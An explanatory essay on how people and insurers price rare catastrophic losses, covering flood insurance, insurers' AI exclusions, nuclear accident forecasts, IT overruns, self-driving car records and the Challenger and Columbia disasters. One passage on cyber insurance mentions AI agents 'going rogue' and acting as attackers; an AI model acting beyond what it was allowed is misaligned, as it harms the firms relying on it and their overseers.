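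The options market may once have underweighted rare losses. Before the crash of October 1987, put options with strike prices far below the market cost roughly what a standard formula with no allowance for crashes implied. They have cost much more since. Investors did not apply the lesson elsewhere. In the 2000s, buyers of AAA tranches took on a similar risk for much less pay, relying on a credit rating instead of a contract that named the loss. Most technologies resemble the tranches, because nobody quotes a daily price for their worst failure.

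### Flood, theft and the homeowner

Households choose insurance with less help than fund managers, and many buy the wrong kind. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, examined 50,000 American home insurance policies, each with a deductible, the part of a loss the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. Nearly half of the customers chose a $500 deductible over a $1,000 one, typically paying about $100 more a year. Fewer than 5% made a claim in a year, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 a year on average. They would have had to claim one year in five to break even.

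People are much less willing to insure against large, rare losses. *Disaster Insurance Protection* (Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, 1978) reports interviews from the 1970s with about 2,000 American homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,000 in earthquake-prone areas. The federal government subsidised flood cover heavily, but most people had not bought it, and many knew little about it. Those who do buy it often let it lapse. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) found that the median policy lasted only two to four years, less time than people usually stay in a home.

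*Behavioral Bias and the Demand for Bicycle and Flood Insurance* (Browne, Knoller and Richter, 2015) studied one German insurer whose customers could add either kind of cover to their home policy. This leaves less room for other explanations than comparing different people with different insurers. The customers preferred to insure against bicycle theft, which is common and causes a small loss, over flooding, which is rare and ruinous.

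Going without flood insurance is close to what we would expect if people underweight rare catastrophes, but homeowners may also be counting on government aid. The German government paid out a great deal of aid after the Elbe floods of 2002, while people don't expect it to replace a stolen bicycle. Economists use the term "charity hazard" for going without cover because someone else will probably pay. A homeowner who counts on aid may have judged the flood risk correctly and passed part of the loss to taxpayers, so that part is an external loss.

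### Swiss and Dutch floods

Studies of how people weight the odds of a flood have produced conflicting results. Botzen, Thepaut and Banerjee (2025) review several in *Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks*. In Switzerland, Glatt and colleagues told people the odds of an extreme flood and found that they overweighted the odds, and so wanted more protection than standard theory predicts. In the Netherlands, Robinson and Botzen had homeowners decide whether to buy flood insurance in an experiment, and found that they generally underweighted very low probabilities.

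Botzen and colleagues point out that floods are much less likely in the Netherlands than elsewhere in Europe and have historically been rare. But nationality cannot be the whole explanation, because in an earlier Dutch survey Botzen and van den Bergh found that people would pay more for flood insurance than standard models predict, and attributed this partly to people overweighting small probabilities.

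A better explanation is that people have a threshold of concern. They ignore a risk completely if its probability is below the threshold, and may overweight it if the probability is above. *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports signs of this in the laboratory. When people bid for insurance against a 1% chance of a loss, some offered nothing and others offered several times the expected loss. The average bid could show overweighting, underweighting or neither, depending on how many people were in each group.

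Suppose a homeowner ignores any risk below 1 in 100 a year. If a flood has a 1 in 200 chance each year and would cost $100,000, the expected cost is $500 a year, but this homeowner will turn down cover at $300. The same person might take the risk seriously when it is stated as a 14% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. Robinson and Botzen recommend a related remedy, which is to sell flood cover in one policy with cover for more common risks so that the combined probability passes the threshold. The $100 tool's daily risk of 1 in 10,000 is also easy to dismiss, but it adds up to a 22% chance of failure within ten years, which is hard to dismiss.

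Turner and Landry, whose work Botzen and colleagues also review, found that American homeowners tended to overestimate how likely a flood was and underestimate the damage. These errors are in opposite directions, so a survey of only their probability estimates would make these homeowners look too cautious. Gallagher found that Americans bought more flood insurance after a nearby flood, but that the effect faded over the following years. House prices in parts of Colorado prone to wildfire likewise fell after fires and recovered within a few years. People who buy insurance after a disaster and later cancel it are usually uninsured when the next one happens, even though the odds may not have changed.

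### Insurers and the risks of AI

A firm that can't judge the risk of a rare failure could ask an insurer to judge it. An insurer that covered the $100 tool's $2 million loss would expect to pay out $50,000 a year per firm. It would have to charge at least that much, which is twice what the tool saves, so an accurate quote would stop the firm from buying a bad tool. This only works if the insurer can set a price, and many insurers have chosen to exclude AI risks.

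Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One exclusion, from W. R. Berkley, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose coverage if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI played a part. AIG obtained permission to exclude generative AI but said it had no plans to do so. A filing therefore shows only that an insurer wants the option to refuse coverage.

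Counts of what insurers still cover depend on which policies are included. Allen reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, comparing 14 AI risks with eight ordinary types of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, 9 have limited cover and 13 have cover available. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 products and exclusions, including specialist AI policies. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 combinations and claimed to offer cover in 243 (53%). Leung and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound because they relied on marketing material as well as filings, and contracts may promise less. Ordinary policies are losing AI cover while a small specialist market grows, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per client.

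Many other policies neither include AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that it could lead to disputed claims. Leung and colleagues note that if a fake video of an executive tricks a company into sending money, a special policy may pay for the response, but recovering the money depends on the wording of a separate crime policy. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, describes four scenarios published by the insurer AXA XL, from deepfake fraud to an outage at an AI provider, each involving different policies.

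AI agents make cyber policies even harder to word. Some policies cover the actions of a "user", which may not include a rogue agent if the term means an employee or contractor. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, report that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policies, and that companies are asking whether an autonomous system fits the usual definition of an attacker.

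Silent cover is also a sign that insurers neglected the risk. Allen quotes a February 2026 finding by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. He also cites an estimate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurer, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in silent cover that nobody had priced. If that is right, insurers were charging nothing for those losses, even though rare losses are their business. Their clients may have neglected the risk too. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, tells insurance brokers that most of their clients have not checked whether the new exclusions affect them.

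### A thin and lopsided loss record

Insurers price most risks from past claims, and AI has produced few usable ones. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, although it is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz, the insurer that produced both rankings, thinks that most AI losses are recorded under labels such as cyber or product liability, and that most insurers cannot yet track them. Another explanation is that businesses exaggerate the danger, and the data do not settle which is right.

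Records from outside the industry show more cases. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright dominate these cases, and companies that merely use AI hardly appear. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, so the total depends heavily on what one counts. Patent claims made up 11.9% of those lawsuits and copyright claims 11.2%.

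Court records also leave out much of what goes wrong. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared an incident database with opinions from American federal courts. Failures and limitations of the AI systems made up 261 incidents, about 26% of the database, but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. An actuary who relied on lawsuits would have good data on copyright but almost none on these failures, which are the losses a firm using the $100 tool would want to know about.

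Past losses don't yet show how large the worst loss from AI could be. They range from the CAD 812 that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an AIUC estimate that an AI catastrophe could do $100 billion of direct damage, more than 60 times the settlement. AIUC sells AI insurance and gains if clients worry, but its estimate can't be ruled out from past losses, which include no such catastrophe.

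### Does the retreat slow adoption?

Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that insurers have become the main regulators of AI in American business. In the past, insurers made fire safety codes and workplace precautions a condition of cover. With AI, most have withdrawn without setting conditions that a firm could meet. Many companies will treat an activity they cannot insure as nearly forbidden, so the effect could resemble strict regulation that no legislature passed. His recommendations include an anonymous database of AI incidents, better ways to verify how firms use AI, and a federal guarantee for catastrophic losses. The OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* also urges insurers to require good risk management instead of excluding AI.

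The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect the worries to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a dedicated market to form, as one did for cyber attacks. Allen replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to form, which he considers too long. He also accepts much of the argument of Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage and did little to make their clients safer.

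Insurance exclusions would slow adoption only if firms take uninsured losses seriously, and survey evidence suggests they do. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted cover for AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But homeowners also worry about floods and then fail to buy cover. If firms underweight rare failures in the same way, exclusions will slow them down very little, and more of them will adopt AI without insurance for the losses. Slower adoption would also be a benefit when a tool's losses exceed its gains, as with the $100 tool.

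AI suppliers bear little of the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other developers offer comparable terms, though developers do cover customers against some copyright claims. Large companies can absorb the remaining losses, but small ones often cannot, and their own customers then bear the loss.

### When insurance makes an industry safer

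Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a firm that no longer pays for failures has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sets out when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, an outcome he calls a net regulatory effect.

The $100 tool illustrates his argument. Suppose the tool has a 2.5% chance of failing each year, a failure does $2 million of damage, and a firm with only $500,000 in assets could halve the failure rate by paying $15,000 a year for monitoring. Monitoring would prevent $25,000 of expected damage a year, so it is worth the money. But the firm can lose no more than $500,000, which makes it "judgment-proof". Its own expected loss would fall by only $6,250, so it won't pay for monitoring. If an insurer covers the whole $2 million and never checks on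 the firm, the firm saves nothing by monitoring. If the insurer cuts the premium by $20,000 for firms that monitor, the firm will do it, and the insurer will still save an expected $5,000 a year.

Trout thinks insurance can help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a firm's customers. Bystanders can't punish a company for hurting them the way customers can, and psychological biases about rare disasters are strongest in these cases. He finds several distortions among leading AI developers, including a race for market share, overconfident founders and a shared reputation that one company's accident could ruin.

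The same distortions make developers unlikely to buy enough cover on their own. The firm with $500,000 would have to pay at least $50,000 a year to insure the full $2 million, though its own expected loss is $12,500. Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement that leading developers insure against catastrophes, preferably with one specialised insurer that they own together. Cyber insurers lost their leverage by undercutting each other on price, and a single insurer would have no rivals to undercut it. He would also bar developers from relying solely on captives, which are subsidiaries that a company sets up to insure itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives.

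Trout works for AIUC, although other organisations funded this research. His framework is based on economic theory and past cases, including nuclear power and terrorism, so applying it to AI is a prediction. The framework also requires an insurer that can tell a careful developer from a careless one.

### What an insurer's refusal reveals

An insurer's refusal to offer coverage could mean that the risk is high, that nobody knows how high it is, or that one event could harm many clients at once. A high risk alone is a weak reason to refuse, because insurers can charge more for it, as they do for hurricanes.

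An unknown risk is harder to price. The Geneva Association judged that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability. Allen explains that these tests concern the largest possible loss, the size of an average loss, and the gap between what clients and insurers know. Clients know how they use AI and insurers mostly don't, so the riskiest clients are the most eager to buy. An insurer that can't tell which clients are riskiest must either charge everyone as if they were or not offer coverage.

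The third reason does not depend on how risky the technology is for any one client. Suppose an insurer covers the $100 tool at 1,000 firms for a year and must earn 10% on the capital it holds in reserve.

| | Firms fail independently | One fault hits every firm |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $50 million | $50 million |
| Years with no claims | almost none | 97.5% |
| Reserve needed | $80 million, enough in all but about 1 year in 500 | $2 billion |
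| Yearly cost of the reserve | $8 million | $200 million |
| Premium per firm, before other costs | $58,000 | $250,000 |

Each firm faces the same odds and the same loss in both columns, but cover costs more than four times as much in the second. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

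The cover that insurers do sell helps show why they exclude other risks. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, which suggests that ignorance of the risk was the obstacle. Leung and colleagues rate AI's factual errors as insurable on all six of their criteria, and several specialist policies advertise cover for them. The failure of a model that many companies share fails three of the criteria, because the losses are not independent, have no clear ceiling and cost too much to cover. They found no publicly offered product that covers such a failure across many clients. They also describe exclusions as a choice by particular insurers, since others will take many of the same risks.

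Insurers seem to refuse cover more because losses are unknown and shared than because they are high, so a firm that cannot get cover learns little about whether its tool is worth buying. Private insurers would not cover early American reactors at any price the utilities could pay, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made the government responsible for the largest losses. The insurers refused because a single accident could cost so much, and their refusal was no guide to how often reactors would fail.

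## Accident and project records: predicted and actual failure rates

When insurers refused to cover the first American reactors, nobody knew how often reactors would fail. The world's reactors have since run for about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), so we can check some of the early forecasts.

### Core melts, forecast and actual

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, or nearly $60 billion in 2013 prices. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

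The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gave a more careful estimate. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and about 60 others spent three years working out how the fuel in a reactor's core might melt. Commercial reactors of the type they studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a rate as high as one melt in 67 reactor-years, so the team had to calculate the risk from the chances of individual failures. They used event trees, which trace what could follow an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, as each safety system works or fails. They also used fault trees, which work backwards from the failure of a system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths gave an estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

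Commercial power reactors have since had three major core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima in Japan in 2011, where three reactors melted. The Primer Desk, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts 20,163 reactor-years through 2024. The table leaves out partial melts at a few early or experimental reactors.

| | Core melts | Reactor-years | One melt per |
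|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 estimate | | | 20,000 reactor-years |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | about 20,000 | 6,700 reactor-years |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | about 20,000 | 4,000 reactor-years |
| American reactors only | 1 | about 5,000 | 5,000 reactor-years |

The actual rate is three to five times the estimate on every count, but with so few accidents, this is weaker evidence against the estimate than it seems. If the estimate were exactly right, there would still be an 8% chance of three or more accidents worldwide by now, and a 22% chance of at least one in the United States. In addition, Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team did not study.

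Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years from the historical record, and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents. They warned that more than one such accident could happen within a decade. None had happened by the end of 2024, but even at their estimated rate, the chance of having none by then was better than one in three.

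At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out the backup power for several reactors at once. Critics had already found that the 1975 method handled such common-cause failures poorly. A review group led by Harold Lewis of the University of California at the NRC's request could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low (Lewis, 1979). But it concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because nobody could quantify common-cause failures. In January 1979, ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC announced that it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, though it supported wider use of the method.

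Rasmussen's team seems to have misjudged the size of the worst accidents by more than the frequency of core melts. They expected most melts to kill nobody and do little damage outside the plant, which is roughly what happened at Three Mile Island. Their worst case would do $14 billion of damage, about $60 billion in 2013 prices, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year. Fukushima will cost at least $170 billion. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the team left out damage to the plant itself and considered one reactor at a time. But if a loss that large really has a one-in-a-billion chance per reactor-year, the chance of seeing one in 20,000 reactor-years is only 1 in 50,000.

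### Smaller accidents, larger disasters

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, used past losses rather than safety models to study nuclear accidents. They collected 174 accidents since 1946, at sites from uranium mines to power plants, and estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. Accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent from the 1970s, and since Chernobyl the rate has stayed at about two or three a year for every 1,000 reactors, or roughly one a year worldwide.

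The median cost of nuclear accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the worst accidents became far more costly. Losses since 1980 fit a power law with an exponent α of about 0.55, so an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. Each tenfold increase in cost therefore adds more to the expected loss than the previous one. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents.

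When α is below 1, the average loss depends entirely on the largest possible loss. Wheatley and colleagues calculated that accidents would cost about $1.5 billion a year on average if none could be worse than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the worst could cost ten times as much. They write that damage could reach tens of trillions of dollars in places such as New York City and Zurich, which both had a working nuclear plant fairly nearby at the time.

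Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the changes after Three Mile Island may have removed small failures and left rare, larger ones, which is the pattern Cook described. Their data are some of the best available evidence for that pattern, but they studied only 59 accidents above $20 million since 1980, and the shape of the tail depends on a handful of them. They also think plants began reporting more small accidents after 1979, which would lower the median cost even if nothing had become safer.

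Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's forecasts of nuclear accidents are uncertain. In 2015 they estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. Their 2016 paper, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, lengthened that period to 65 to 150 years, with a standard error of about 50%.

Specialists in probabilistic safety analysis, the modern form of Rasmussen's method, have two main objections to such comparisons. One is that many of their models cover only faults that begin inside the plant during normal operation, so nobody should expect them to match a record that includes accidents caused by tsunamis. This objection does not apply to the 1975 estimate, because Rasmussen's team did consider earthquakes and floods. A buyer who takes such a model's figure for the whole risk is also still misled.

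The other objection is that the industry learns from accidents. After Three Mile Island, plants built simulators of their own control rooms, so each accident happens at a somewhat different kind of plant from the last. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same problem with all their clients and still find stable patterns in past losses. Later research on near misses at reactors partly supports the objection. It suggests that the rate of core damage at Western plants has fallen a long way since 1979, to about the level in the industry's models, and that most of the remaining risk comes from events outside the plant.

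The dispute over how often accidents happen does not alter the evidence that their losses have a fat tail. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the losses that safety simulations predict with those from 99 recorded accidents and incidents. It found a fat tail in the recorded losses but a thin one in the simulated losses.

### How a technology can fail often and kill few

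A technology can fail more often than its designers forecast and still do less harm than the alternative. The Oxford research group Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 24.6 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. The figure is 2.8 for gas, 0.04 for wind and 0.03 for nuclear power. The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and about 2,300 from Fukushima, nearly all caused by the evacuation. Other estimates for Chernobyl are much higher because they include cancers expected over decades. But even with 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl, the nuclear rate would be about 0.6, a fortieth of coal's.

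We can work out how deadly a core melt would have to be for nuclear power to match coal. The average reactor now produces about 6.7 terawatt-hours a year, and coal plants producing the same amount would kill about 165 people. At one accident per 6,700 reactor-years,

165 × 6,700 ≈ 1.1 million deaths.

A core-melt accident would have to kill 1.1 million people on average to make nuclear power as deadly as coal, or about 130,000 to make it as deadly as gas. The coal figure was 3.3 million under the 1975 estimate of a core melt's probability, 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, before that estimate was corrected to 1 in 6,700. The correction makes no practical difference to the comparison. The death rate for coal comes from European plants, and a modern plant with good filters kills fewer people.

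The financial losses also look smaller when spread over the electricity produced. Reactors generated 2,812 terawatt-hours in 2025, so Wheatley and colleagues' $1.5 billion a year works out to about 50 cents per megawatt-hour, and $5.5 billion to about $2. American households pay well over $100 per megawatt-hour. However, a single accident can cost one country $170 billion within a few days, with taxpayers bearing much of it, whereas coal's deaths are spread over millions of people and many years.

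Estimates of the lives saved by nuclear power are more contentious. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, climate scientists then at NASA and Columbia University, calculated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. Sovacool, one of the three researchers who studied the accident costs, criticised this work with several colleagues. In *Response to Comment on 'Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions'*, Kharecha and Hansen denied choosing the worst estimates for coal and said they had used averages and given the ranges. The total depends on what countries would have built instead of reactors, which nobody can observe.

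A clearer case of fear causing harm followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that about 1,600 more people than expected died on American roads in the 12 months after the attacks, several times the number aboard the four hijacked planes. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan of the University of Michigan calculated in 2003 that attacks on that scale would have to happen about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving on rural interstate highways.

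The number of road deaths caused by the September 11 attacks is uncertain. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon controlled for weather, road conditions and trends over time, and estimated in 2009 that there may have been as many as 2,300. Another group found that fatal crashes rose in the Northeast even though people there did not drive more, and attributed the rise to stress and drinking. Longer queues at airport security also gave people a reason other than fear to drive. Still, fear probably caused a good share of the extra driving, and people who drove out of fear chose a more dangerous way to travel than flying.

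These travellers had just watched a disaster on television, and the engineers of 1975 had never seen a core melt, so both cases fit the idea that people judge risks by how easily examples come to mind.

### Large IT projects

Engineers have made few checkable forecasts about reactors, but organisations often buy new computer systems and usually write down a budget first. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) compared the planned and actual costs of 1,471 information technology projects worth $241 billion. About 80% were American federal projects. The rest came from audit reports by the American and British governments and from 20 private organisations.

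The average project cost 27% more than planned, but few projects were near that average, so a firm could not rely on a 30% reserve to cover its overrun.

| Final cost | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| More than 30% under budget | 6% |
| Between 30% under and 48% over | 77% |
| More than 48% over budget | 17% |

The middle group went over budget by about 4% on average and the extreme group by 197%, which means the extreme projects cost about three times their budgets. They contribute about 33 percentage points (17% × 197%) to an average overrun of only 27%, so the other projects taken together came in under budget. An earlier study of 867 projects at a single organisation found a stronger version of this pattern, with an average overrun of 286% even though half the projects finished at least 38% under budget.

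The tail is much thinner than the one for nuclear accidents. Budzier and Flyvbjerg estimated its exponent at 2.1. By the formula for the average above a threshold, projects that exceed 1.48 times their budget should cost an average of 1.48 × 2.1/1.1, or about 2.8, times their budget, which is close to the observed figure. A large organisation can therefore learn the real risk from its own records, if it keeps them. An organisation that runs five projects has a 61% chance of at least one extreme overrun, so a manager who budgets for the usual small overrun is ignoring something that colleagues have probably seen.

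Project costs also leave out some of the worst losses. In 2003 the clothing company Levi Strauss set out to replace its old computer systems worldwide, and analysts put the cost at $5 million before consultants' fees. When the new system went live in the United States in 2008, the company's three American distribution centres stopped working for a week. It reported a loss of $192.5 million, most of which would not appear as a cost overrun.

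The sample probably makes IT projects look somewhat worse than they are, because government auditors tend to investigate projects in trouble. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also counted a federal project as finished only if it had spent at least 90% of its budget, which would exclude any that finished well under budget. Only 20 of about 200 private organisations took part, and they may have kept better records than the others, which could bias the results the other way.

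Budzier and Flyvbjerg blame the extreme overruns on "Black Swan blindness", managers' tendency to ignore rare outcomes even when they consult past results. But the overruns could have other causes. A department that wants its project approved may knowingly propose too low a budget, fooling only the people who approve it. Even honest estimates would produce overruns, because organisations tend to approve the proposals that look cheapest, and some look cheap only because someone underestimated the cost. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also mention an experiment in which 44% of managers became more cautious once the choices included a ruinous loss, so some managers do pay attention to rare losses when shown them.

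### Self-driving cars

RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they were safer than human drivers. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would therefore need

3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

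Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost as many as RAND's figure, but people have died in crashes involving them. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo. Neither crash seems to have been Waymo's fault, but RAND's rate for human drivers also counts deaths regardless of fault.

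At the national rate, human drivers covering the same distance as Waymo's cars would have about three deaths, with a 43% chance of two or fewer. If the two known deaths are the only ones, Waymo's record is compatible with a death rate twice that of human drivers, or with one much lower than theirs. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes, and it has had about three of these against an expected 58. Most fatal crashes resemble serious-injury crashes, so Waymo's cars probably have a lower death rate too, but the evidence for this is indirect.

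The evidence on common crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 841 fewer such crashes. It also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. An independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Differences in what counts as a crash could not plausibly explain gaps this large.

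Within a single city, evidence quickly becomes scarce as crashes become more severe. Waymo (2026) reported statistically significant reductions in injury crashes in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over that distance, with a 30% chance of having none. RAND estimated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 40 years to reach RAND's figure.

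The driving conditions also limit the conclusions that Waymo's 271 million miles can support. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' warning that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and none of its cities gets much snow. The company has also changed its software and moved into new areas, such as airports, while collecting the miles, so they come from many versions of the system.

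### What adopters knew at the time

A gap between a forecast and an outcome does not show what persuaded anyone to adopt a technology. American utilities had ordered almost all the reactors that the country built in the twentieth century before the *Reactor Safety Study* came out in October 1975, so its estimate of 1 in 20,000 cannot have been the reason for those orders. The utilities may have believed the experts of 1957, who thought a catastrophe was a one-in-a-million event, and so underestimated the loss. Or they may have cared little about the exact figure because the Price-Anderson Act limited what they would have to pay, which made much of the loss external. The number of core melts would be the same in either case, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

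The IT records have the same gap. They show the budget managers approved, but not whether managers believed it. Finding out would require the memos and minutes from before the decision, which organisations seldom release unless a disaster leads to an inquiry.

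## Case studies: how warning signs come to be accepted

The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* was one of the few to publish what people wrote before a disaster. These documents show what engineers and managers believed each time they decided to fly.

### Damaged seals that kept passing review

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. It was the shuttle program's 25th flight. The failure began at a joint between steel sections of one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The cold that morning left the rubber too stiff to seal that joint properly, and flame escaped through it.

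After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers examining the recovered boosters found that gas had eroded one of the O-rings. The design allowed for no erosion. More damage appeared in 1984 and 1985. After a January 1985 flight, launched at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot that had blown past the first ring. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 flights before the Challenger accident, and seven of those flights had damage in joints of this kind.

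In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman explains how managers justified continuing to fly. On the January 1985 flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman compares this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements behind it were twice the predicted value and others were half.

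### The night before the launch

The forecast for 28 January was far colder than for any earlier launch. On the evening of the 27th, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. NASA managers objected that Thiokol had cleared earlier flights with damaged rings, and that one of those flights had launched at 75°F, so the evidence did not show that cold was to blame. During a break requested by Thiokol's managers, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. The officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

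The debate turned largely on the flights with damage, and among those alone temperature seems to matter little. The undamaged flights change the picture. All four flights launched below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

35 ÷ 8,855 ≈ 1 in 250.

Nobody did this calculation that night. The engineers had suspected for a year that cold was a problem, so choosing to check temperature does not depend on hindsight.

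### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. He found similar gaps in the estimates for particular parts.

| Source of the estimate | Part | Chance of failure per flight |
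|---|---|---|
| Range safety officer, from about 2,900 past flights | One solid rocket | 1 in 25 |
| The same officer, for mature designs | One solid rocket | 1 in 50, perhaps 1 in 100 with great care |
| Independent consultant | Main engines | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | Main engines | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the engines' manufacturer | Main engines | 1 in 10,000 |
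| NASA management | Main engines | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA officials answered that the rocket record came from uncrewed flights, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The shuttle retired in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, or about one per 68 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

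The first 24 safe flights could not have settled the argument. Even at a risk of 1 in 68 per flight, there was a 70% chance of no losses in 24 flights, and by the rule of three the record was compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 8. The engineers were probably too optimistic as well, since a later NASA analysis put the risk on the early flights at about 1 in 10. But the managers did not need to wait for a loss to see the danger. Feynman points out that if a vehicle is as dangerous as 1 in 100, its flights will show troubles and near failures along the way, such as the eroded rings.

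The loss of *Columbia* followed a similar course. A piece of insulating foam fell from the shuttle's fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing another seven people. Investigators found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights for which they had pictures. The design did not allow for foam loss either, but managers had come to treat it as a matter for repair between flights. They turned down engineers' requests for photographs of the wing while *Columbia* was in orbit.

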